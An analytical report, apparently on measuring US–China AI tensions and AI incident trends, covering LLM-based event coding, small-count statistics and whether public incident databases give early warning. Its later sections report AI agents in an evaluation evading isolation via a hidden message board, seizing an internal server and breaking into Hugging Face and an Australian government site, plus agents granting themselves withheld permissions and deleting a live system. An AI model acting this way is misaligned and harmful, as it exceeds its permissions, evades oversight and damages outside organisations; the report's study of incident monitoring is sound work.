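The models were therefore good at telling friendly acts from hostile ones, and the codebook helped them separate statements from actions. They were much less reliable at identifying the exact type of action. An older specialised system with hand-written rules scored 0.824 on the 15 categories. The four models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable, so 0.633 is probably a poor guide to what a monitor could achieve now.

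Listing the same codebook entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the answers on a sample of 312 examples. If a monitor's staff reorganised their instructions mid-series, the effect on the answers could look like a shift in international relations. Before changing the model or the instructions, they would need to recode some old events and compare the results.

In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, Fan (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search for the important events between two countries in a given year and score them on the Goldstein scale, instead of coding every article. The resulting database has 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024. In a test on 200 combinations of country pair and year, trained coders compiled their own lists of events without seeing the model's. Their yearly scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's and 0.76 with each other's. Three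 of the model's 856 events in the test were fabricated.

Fan selects important events, which avoids counting a story again whenever another newspaper prints it. The list for the US and Russia in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, has only six entries. However, events from 2022 can be chosen with hindsight about which ones turned out to matter, while a live monitor has to choose within days. Six events a year are also far too few for a weekly series.

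### Scoring a week in November

Small decisions can change the result a lot, as the third week of November 2026 shows. The scores below are illustrative but in line with Fan's list for 2022, which gives sweeping sanctions −7.5, a condemnation at the United Nations −4.5 and a prisoner exchange +7.

| Date | Actor | Target | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | US Commerce Department | China | Restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | −7 |
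| November 17 | Chinese foreign ministry | US | Condemns the rule | −4 |
| November 17 | Chinese commerce ministry | US | Threatens countermeasures | −5 |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi | Each other | Meet and praise the relationship | +3 |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi | Each other | Agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | +6 |
| November 19 | Trump | Unclear | Calls the US the world leader and rejects global regulation | Not scored |

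The five scores add up to −7, and their average is −1.4. By either measure it was a mildly hostile week.

The new rule is the easiest event to code. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, so a coder could reasonably treat the rule as less severe than a full embargo and give it −4.

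China replied through two ministries. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted. Many coders would merge the two statements into one event, because they came from one government on the same day about the same rule. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* makes them harder to tell apart, because it mentions countermeasures but quotes only the foreign ministry.

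The agreement on military AI is the most doubtful entry. Bessent announced it on television the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A coder who relied on the Chinese account would record an appeal for cooperation, scored at perhaps +3, instead of an agreement.

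Trump's speech to the Asia-Pacific summit has no clear target. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts the speech with China's support for global rules. On that reading it would be a mild rebuff to Beijing, but Trump may equally have been boasting to the other leaders.

Repetition has a larger effect than any of these choices. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (The Straits Times) and *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) also report the commerce ministry's threat. With Global Times, that makes three reports of one threat, and a popular wire story could easily appear on 20 websites.

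| How the week is coded | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | −7 | −1.4 |
| The two Chinese replies count as one threat | −3 | −0.75 |
| The replies count as one, and the chip rule scores −4 | 0 | 0 |
| The agreement is only an appeal (+3) | −10 | −2.0 |
| The threat counts three times | −17 | −2.4 |
| The threat counts 20 times | −102 | −4.3 |
| The friendly meeting counts 20 times | +50 | +2.1 |

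The same week can therefore look hostile, neutral or friendly. Removing duplicates eliminates the most extreme results, but the week could still score either −10 or 0.

Totals and averages can also move in opposite directions. If the foreign ministry had made one more complaint, worth −1, the total would have fallen to −8, but the average would have risen slightly, from −1.40 to −1.33, even though China had been more hostile.

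### A worse week without any sanctions

For comparison, the American advisory in the dispute over distillation in the week of September 7 scores −4 on the same scale, and Bessent's threat of sanctions scores −5. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations (−4) and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies (−5).

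| | Week of September 7 | Week of November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile words | −18 | −9 |
| Hostile acts | 0 | −7 |
| Cooperation | 0 | +9 |
| Total | −18 | −7 |
| Average | −4.5 | −1.4 |

By the average, September was about three times as tense as November, although governments only exchanged words that month. The US restricted trade in November, but the presidents' meeting offset the rule in the score. A Chinese company that had lost access to rented chips would probably disagree that things had improved. Publishing the first three rows separately would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to decide how many friendly meetings offset an export control.

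Deduplication can also introduce errors. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), as published on September 10, includes the commerce ministry's threat. Another version of the story, on a Miami television station's website, quotes only the foreign ministry, which called for more cooperation. Software would probably classify the two as copies and might keep only one. If it kept the Miami version and had no other source for the threat, September's total would be −13 instead of −18.

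### Cooperation attracts less attention

The geopolitical risk index does not track cooperation, so it can fall in a month without threats or wars but cannot show that relations have improved. Wars and sanctions tend to get more coverage, but about 83% of the events in Fan's database are cooperative, which suggests that the index leaves out most of what happens between countries.

Journalists also differ in how seriously they take a cooperative event. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports none, but quotes analysts who considered the new working groups important. It also quotes Trump saying that the US was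 "not going to be putting on brakes". A language model could reasonably code the summit as an agreement, a vow to stay ahead, or both.

Routine cooperation gets even less coverage. American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on November 13, but China's commerce ministry didn't announce it until six days later, the day the presidents met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board deals with trade in general, but talks about AI could go just as unnoticed. If officials use the incident channel to prevent a misunderstanding, they may have good reasons to keep the call secret, and a monitor would then find no more coverage than if the channel did not exist.

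News coverage also shows conflict between companies more readily than cooperation. The September advisory urged American developers to share information about distillation campaigns. They would presumably do this in private, whereas a lawsuit between two of them would be reported within hours. An analyst can reduce the bias by looking for meetings, joint statements and technical agreements as carefully as for threats, but will still miss secret cooperation.

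### Does talk of a race record rivalry or create it?

Many articles describe AI development as a race between the US and China. Some scholars and campaigners think this language helps create the rivalry it describes. If they are right, an index of tension based on this language would partly measure a lobbying campaign.

Their best evidence is that powerful people use the idea of an AI race to get what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war". The advertisement linked to a five-point plan. The investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such arguments, includes a white paper in which a technology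 lobby group attacked competition laws as a threat to America's innovation race with China. CSET found that the Americans who most often used competitive language to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Talk of a race can also cause one, because if each government believes the other will never slow down, neither has a reason to slow down first. CSET warns that the perception of an arms race could lead governments to neglect safety and could make cooperation harder. Trump justified his refusal to slow down by saying that China wanted to stop American progress.

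Others think the language mostly describes a rivalry that would exist anyway. Neorealist scholars, as summarised by He and Heeks, believe that competition between great powers follows inevitably from a change in the balance of power, because a rising state threatens the leading one. On this view, the US would restrict China's access to chips and China would try to catch up even if nobody had ever used the phrase "AI race", because advanced AI has military uses.

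Caldara and Iacoviello's results give this side some support. In their model of the years 1986 to 2019, an unexpected rise in hostile acts led to a sharp rise in threats, but a rise in threats led to only a small, brief rise in acts. This suggests that hostile talk follows events more than it causes them. But the model assumes that a new threat does not affect acts immediately, and the index covers wars and terrorism, where the motives may be quite different. In the model, threats also reduced business investment even when acts stayed constant, so alarming language can have real effects.

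CSET's figures don't settle whether competitive language encouraged the rivalry that followed. The number of articles with such language rose up to 2019, which fits the idea that it did. But their share of AI coverage had been below its peak since 2015, even as relations got worse.

Timing also does little to show whether public statements influenced an individual decision. When the US published its chip rule on November 16, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for protecting America's lead in "the race for super intelligence". His statement came after the rule and so cannot have caused it, but years of similar statements may have made the rule easier to adopt. The House had passed a bill on remote access to American technology in January, and officials often prepare such measures for months before announcing them.

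Both explanations are probably partly right. Competition for chips and military advantage is real, and some of the people who talk about it gain from making it sound unavoidable. A monitor should therefore count race language separately from threats and sanctions, and record who used it and why. CSET's categories are a good start because they distinguish people who use the idea of an arms race to demand action from those who use it to explain events or who criticise it. Otherwise, an article arguing that AI is not an arms race would be counted as a sign of rising tension.

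## What can be inferred when serious events are few?

Hostile statements between governments are frequent enough to score every week, but deaths linked to AI are rare in the public record. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one American suicide linked to a chatbot among the OECD monitor's entries for 2024. Chance alone can double or halve numbers this small, so even a real change in risk is hard to recognise.

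### How much can chance do?

The **Poisson model** describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. House fires in a large city are a rough example. If the average is λ events per period, the chance of exactly k events is

**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!**

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). Suppose a harm occurs once a year on average. The chance of a year without it is 37%, the chance of exactly one case is also 37%, and the chance of two is 18%. A quiet year followed by a year with two cases is therefore quite ordinary, even if nothing has changed.

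An analyst has the opposite problem, as do workplace safety managers, because they know the count but not the average. American firms often compare contractors by their recordable injuries per 200,000 working hours, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculate that one injury in that many hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66, and two injuries with 0.55 to 7.29. The ranges overlap so much that a rise from one injury to two is little evidence that a firm has become less safe.

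For rare events, their method reduces to a formula that works on a pocket calculator. If N is the count, the 95% interval for the average is approximately

**N + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(N + 0.96)**

| Events counted | Averages compatible with the count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 18 |
| 30 | 21 to 43 |
| 100 | 82 to 122 |

These intervals allow only for chance. They do not cover unreported events, false positives or duplicates.

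### When nothing has happened yet

A count of zero also has a confidence interval. The chance of seeing no events when the average is λ is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. An analyst who has seen none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average for the period is below 3, a result known as the **rule of three**. If a database has no case of a certain kind of disaster in 36 months, the true rate could still be as high as about one a year.

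The rule also works for counts of trials instead of lengths of time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without any deaths. If nobody has died in n operations and n is above 30, the risk of death could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

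None of the Loss of Control Observatory's first 698 cases got the top score of 9. By the rule of three, the share of qualifying cases that would score 9 could still be as high as 0.4%. At July's pace of 306 cases, that would be about one a month.

For very rare harms, the rule requires a great deal of evidence. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The article puts the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. If there were one death, they would need about 435 million miles. The small test fleets of the time could not come close to these distances, but American self-driving cars covered an estimated 187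 million miles in 2025 alone.

The upper limit is not a best guess, because one would also expect three years without a disaster if the disaster happened once a century or were impossible. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that doing so can make these effects look more common than they are.

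On the other hand, the limit is too low if events can go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If a database records only half of all disasters of some kind, 36 months without an entry are compatible with two such disasters a year.

### From 2 cases to 12

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot self-harm cases and found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Could this sixfold rise be due to chance?

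If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 14 entries would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of 12 or more falling in 2025 would then be about 0.6%, so under the Poisson model chance is a poor explanation for the increase. At 95% confidence, the probability that an entry falls in 2025 is between 57% and 98%, which means the 2025 rate was between about 1.3 and 55 times the 2024 rate.

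The same calculation gives very different answers for the other versions of the data.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1.3 to 55 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 to 30 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 4.6 to 23 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 to 158 |

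The OECD's uncleaned entries have the narrowest interval, but only because duplicates and general articles inflate the sample. Removing them leaves four cases. If such cases had been equally likely in both years, at least three of the four would have occurred in 2025 about 31% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of three quarters to a more than hundredfold increase, so they don't show whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

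Even the significant result in the first row does not show that chatbots became more dangerous. The researchers estimate that relevant conversations tripled between the two years. Dividing the ratio in that row by three gives a per-conversation ratio of 2, with an interval from about 0.4 to 18.

### When one event leads to another

Self-driving car incidents fit the Poisson model surprisingly well. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 incidents over 128 months. At that average rate, the model predicts no incidents in 56% of months, and there were none in 57%. In a Poisson process the variance (a measure of how much the counts fluctuate) equals the mean, and here the variance was only 1.2 times the mean.

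Deepfake incidents fit the model much less well. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the spread of deepfake software, monthly counts varied 1.85 times as much as the model predicts. They attribute the extra variation to viral cases, such as the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024. Such a case may inspire imitators and prompt journalists to look for similar ones. A faulty update to a popular chatbot could also make counts uneven, with dozens of incidents in one week and then none for months.

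Clustering makes the true interval wider than the Poisson interval. With a variance 1.85 times the Poisson variance, it should be roughly a third wider (√1.85 is 1.36). When counts are small, this can determine whether a rise is statistically significant. If each underlying development had produced two of the 14 self-harm entries, the evidence would amount to 1 development in 2024 and 6 in 2025. The interval for the ratio would then run from 0.7 to 276, and the rise would no longer be statistically significant.

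Small datasets are also sensitive to choices that seem harmless. When Abraham and colleagues dated the same 75 self-driving incidents by when they happened, one model showed a significant rise of about 44% every 37 months. When they used the dates of the reports instead, the trend was downward. A straight line fitted to the monthly counts, again by date of incident, showed no significant trend.

### When the average depends on the next disaster

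The Poisson model predicts the number of events but not their size. People's heights vary little, so measuring a few hundred people gives a good estimate of the average. Other quantities have a *heavy tail*, meaning extreme values are rare but so large that they dominate the total. Wars are the best-studied example.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their timing was consistent with a Poisson process, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. Their sizes were consistent with a *power law*, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, Clauset estimated α at 1.53.

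This exponent implies that wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds roughly three times as much to the expected total as the step before it, so the average is mathematically infinite. A real war cannot kill more people than exist, but in practice the average still depends mainly on the largest war so far.

In the same data, the median war killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The Second World War alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average of the 95 wars, which is 22 times the median. Anyone who had used the average in 1938 to predict the next decade's war deaths would have greatly underestimated them.

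Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether the world has become safer. A large war, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as this "long peace", which many scholars regard as a real change. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically significant. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, likewise concludes that a few decades of relative peace prove nothing statistically. Clauset's result makes a dramatic improvement unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

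A war's final size is hard to predict from its early signs. Clauset and colleagues found that large wars mostly become large because the fighting escalates. In civil wars, a tenfold or hundredfold increase in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a decrease by the same factor. The length of a war explained only 15% of the variation in its size.

The exponent for wars can't be assumed to hold for AI, and the AI databases are too new to yield a reliable one of their own. But a few entries can already dominate a total in these databases. A language model that read the 12 self-harm entries for 2025 estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, and two general entries accounted for nearly all of them.

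Severity scores have the same weakness. Abraham and colleagues weighted the 75 self-driving incidents from 1 for negligible to 50 for severe, for a total of 180. They used labels designed to capture impact on national security, and two well-known deaths, in a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018, were not labelled severe. Relabelling those two as severe would raise the total to about 275.

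### When last year's system no longer exists

The rule of three assumes that the rate stayed the same throughout the period, but AI products can change a lot in 36 months. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of undesired replies in ChatGPT's conversations about suicide fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October. A record that spans this change covers a mixture of products, some of which nobody uses any more.

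An analyst can start counting again with each new model, so that the estimate describes the system people actually use, but there is then very little data. After five months without an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about seven events a year, so the interval is very wide. A longer record would narrow it, but the estimate would then describe a system that no longer exists.

Growth in use causes a similar problem. Abraham and colleagues used past counts to forecast 0.8 self-driving car incidents for each month from March 2025 to February 2026. The 95% range ran from −0.9 to 2.5, and they acknowledge that a negative number of incidents is impossible. More seriously, the forecast did not account for how far the cars would drive, and their mileage more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. A forecast of incidents per mile, multiplied by expected mileage, would have allowed for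 that growth, but not for any change in how safe the cars were.

### One death, three base rates

To estimate how likely an event is, an analyst has to decide which past events count as the same kind. Statisticians call this group the *reference class*. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. There are at least three defensible estimates of how common such events were in the US in 2024.

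| Reference class | Number in 2024 | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| Individual suicides linked to a chatbot in the OECD monitor | 1 | Once a year |
| All OECD entries that matched the search on chatbots and self-harm | 8 | Every six or seven weeks |
| Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them (estimate) | 2.4 million | Every 13 seconds |

The middle row is the least useful because its count reflects news coverage as well as the number of cases. Which of the other two is more useful depends on the decision it will inform. A coroner or an insurer needs to know about deaths, but an engineer who wants to improve a chatbot's replies should look at conversations, since waiting for deaths would be unethical and far too slow.

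Combining the two classes does not remove the problem of small counts. The AI Incident Database had two suicides for 2024, against an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations, a rate of one per 1.2 million. Given the interval for a count of two, the rate could be between one in 330,000 and one in 4.4 million. That range does not account for uncertainty in the 2.4 million, deaths that nobody connected with a chatbot, or deaths that would have happened anyway.

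A broader class contains more cases, but they have less in common with the event. All 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* involve children, so the boy's death belongs among them. So does a case near Baltimore in which a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed a student. An average over all these incidents would have a narrow interval, but parents could learn almost nothing from it about companion chatbots. Analysts should therefore state which class they chose and show how the answer changes with another reasonable one.

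### Can near misses predict disasters?

If minor incidents and disasters have the same causes, analysts can learn from the many minor ones instead of waiting for disasters. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, proposed a ratio for workplace accidents. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, out of 330 events, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a pyramid.

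Aviation and the nuclear industry have built much of their safety work on the idea that smaller incidents precede every major one and can reveal weaknesses in time to fix them. According to *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work*, people in these industries widely accept this idea. *Scheming in the wild* argues that a rise in AI agents ignoring instructions could warn of worse behaviour, much as near-miss reports do in aviation.

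This argument contains two claims. The first is that investigating a near miss can reveal a dangerous fault, which is hard to dispute. If two aircraft almost collide because of a confusing instruction, rewriting the instruction makes sense whatever the ratio of near misses to crashes. The second is that the *number* of minor incidents predicts the number of disasters, and the evidence for that is mixed.

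*Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found support for Heinrich's pyramid in 13 years of data from more than 27,000 American mines. Less severe incidents could predict deaths in a later year, though with significant caveats. *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) followed more than 50,000 Chilean companies for 28 months and tested whether the proportions of minor and serious accidents stayed the same when the accident rate fell. The proportions changed, so the pyramid failed as a statistical law, but the change was so small that the study still considers minor accidents a useful signal of a firm's safety.

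Hallowell and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion after analysing 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organisations. They found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths. Between 96% and 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and it took at least 100 months of data to predict future injuries reasonably well. The researchers infer that minor injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, which is plausible because a cut finger and a fall from a roof have little in common.

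Their study reports 3.26 trillion working hours, which would require more than 100 million full-time workers for 15 years, so the true figure is probably in the billions. The data would then include few deaths, and the researchers could easily have missed a modest association between injuries and deaths. The studies may also disagree because they make different comparisons. A badly run mine may have both more injuries and more deaths than a well-run one, even if a month with many cut fingers at a construction firm doesn't help predict a death the next month.

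National figures also suggest that injuries and deaths can diverge. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable injuries in the US fell from 8.5 per 200,000 hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190. But the death figure is a count, not a rate. The country was in a recession eight years earlier, and more people at work in 2016 would have meant more deaths even at the same risk. The comparison shows that deaths did not fall nearly as fast as injuries, but it does not show that work became deadlier.

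The Campbell Institute's report recommends redesigning the pyramid, because treating every minor incident as a potential death draws attention away from those that could have killed somebody. For AI, this would mean checking whether the fault behind each minor incident could cause a disaster in a slightly different situation. A chatbot's mistake about the date of a battle usually wouldn't meet this criterion, but an agent's deletion of a test file without permission would. *Scheming in the wild* describes how Claude Code ran a single command that destroyed a live system, including two and a half years of student submissions.

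The Observatory's own cases are a reason to be cautious about simple counts. Most of its minor incidents involve agents that disobeyed or deceived their users, but the most damaging ones, including a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service, may have been due to incompetence. The gravest allegation, in a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, is that a chatbot confirmed a user's paranoid beliefs, which could happen even if agents were perfectly obedient.

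The ratio between minor and serious incidents is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Scheming in the wild* points out that the damage depends on what an agent has access to as well as on how it behaves. An agent that oversteps its permissions once in 10,000 tasks is a nuisance if it is sorting holiday photographs, but could kill people if it is helping to run a power station.

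## Can public reports give warning before serious harm?

A power station operator would want to know that an AI agent oversteps its permissions before giving it access to the controls. Public reports could help in three ways. Detection means learning quickly that an event has happened, so that other possible victims can protect themselves. Trend monitoring means noticing that a kind of event is becoming more common. Forecasting means estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. A monitor can be good at one of these and useless at another.

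### How old is the news?

The OECD's software runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, but that delay begins only when the press covers an event.

Delays at the AI Incident Database vary much more. Atherton lists the date of almost every incident that the editors added from May to July 2026. Forty-one of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 happened during those three months. Another 17 happened before May 2025, including a wrongful arrest in June 2021 and a cryptocurrency scam that the database dates to January 2020.

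A user can post a screenshot within minutes of seeing an agent misbehave, but somebody has to find the post among millions of others. The Loss of Control Observatory's August 28 update covered incidents up to about August 9, so its newest figures were almost three weeks old.

| Source | Typical delay | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Post on X | Minutes, in principle | The moment a user notices |
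| OECD monitor | One to four days | News coverage |
| Observatory's published counts | About three weeks | The newest posts |
| AI Incident Database | Days to years | The event itself |

Because late entries keep arriving, the latest months look too quiet, which can hide a rising trend just when a warning would be most useful. Epidemiologists correct for it with *nowcasting*, which in its simplest form is

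**estimated total = number recorded so far / share usually recorded by this stage**

Suppose a database has 40 incidents for last month, and by this stage it usually has half of a month's eventual total. The estimated total is then 80. This estimate is reliable only if the delay between an incident and its entry in the database is stable. That delay can change if, for example, an editor spends the spring searching old newspapers from Kosovo.

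### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

The best-documented test of public warning is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the platform's internal systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

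Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | None |
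| July 5 | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down | None |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice | None |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads staff to the agents' activity, which they connect with Hugging Face | News coverage of the disclosure |
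| July 21 | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| Early August | | OpenAI describes the earlier events at a security conference |
| August 26 | | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The middle column is OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, but their agreement covered the agents' behaviour and not how OpenAI had investigated it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared only five days after the attack began. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but it still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It took another three days to find evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

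The databases then caught up fairly fast, and most of the delay came before either had anything to record. The OECD's earliest entry on the attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated July 20, the same day as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the usual processing time applied, the entry appeared on the website between July 21 and July 24. The AI Incident Database's editors created their entry on July 22, according to its Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026). For a famous event, human editors can evidently be about as fast as software.

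Detecting a trend from these entries would have been harder. The OECD's monitor had at least eight entries on the attack by August 27, so anyone counting entries would have seen eight break-ins in less than six weeks instead of one. The AI Incident Database has one entry, *Incident 1604* (2026), with 12 reports. Some of the OECD entries also contain errors. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to July 22, which is after OpenAI had admitted responsibility. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the attack to trials of a new feature in OpenAI's coding assistant, but OpenAI's report attributes it to the cybersecurity evaluation, and mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

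### Could outsiders have seen it coming?

People inside OpenAI had three warnings, roughly six weeks, two weeks and six days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these should have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. According to a *New York Times* story listed in Incident 1604, two employees had warned top executives about security months before the attack, and the executives ignored them.

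No public report mentioned any of this before July 11, although the agents did leave traces on public websites. The editor's notes for Incident 1604 describe nearly one million shortened web links that the agents created between July 9 and July 13. In principle, somebody could have noticed the first links two days before the break-in, but nobody could have told from the links alone who made them or what they were for. Outside researchers published a reconstruction of the agents' activity on September 25, more than ten weeks after the break-in.

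There had been more general warnings. In March, *Scheming in the wild* had described agents that gave themselves permissions their users had withheld. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. An attentive reader could therefore have expected an attack of this kind eventually, but would have had no reason to expect it in July or to expect it to involve OpenAI or Hugging Face. The Observatory's counts fell between March and June, which would have been falsely reassuring.

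### Eighty-four days in Australia

A much more specific warning existed by then, but nobody knew about it. On June 18, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 23, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. He said investigations were continuing but no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

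TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach during a review | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the website | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
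| September 23 | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had written only to a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a government minister conceded officials checked that mailbox just once a day. But OpenAI did not know about the breach for 54 of the 84 days. An email on the day of discovery would have cut the delay by 30 days and still arrived a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

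If OpenAI had discovered the breach at once and published it within three weeks, other companies would have had, before July 11, a real example of an agent breaking into an outside organisation's systems. Hugging Face might have tightened its defences before the worse incident, and OpenAI might have stopped its evaluation, although OpenAI had already continued after one internal alert.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the slow disclosures to the need to understand petabytes of activity logs and work with the affected organisations. That is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete first notice, but a weaker one for sending none. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI discovered some incidents late and chose not to disclose others.

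Incident databases can make such a precursor look more useful than it was. The AI Incident Database lists the Australian breach under June 18 and the Hugging Face attack under July 11, but the Australian breach was discovered later, as its higher incident number shows (1707, compared with 1604 for Hugging Face). A researcher who sorted the entries by date would see a small breach followed by a large one, and might wrongly conclude that the database could have given a warning. Any test of a warning system should therefore use only what was in the database on the day of the supposed warning.

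### What disease monitors achieved

Public health has three decades of experience using public reports to look for early signs of outbreaks. ProMED, an email service founded in 1994, publishes expert-reviewed reports of possible outbreaks. On February 10, 2003, it carried a question from a doctor who had heard that people were dying and hospitals closing in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The next day, China reported 305 cases of the disease now known as SARS. The outbreak had begun in November, so ProMED's report came one day before the official announcement but almost three months after the first known case.

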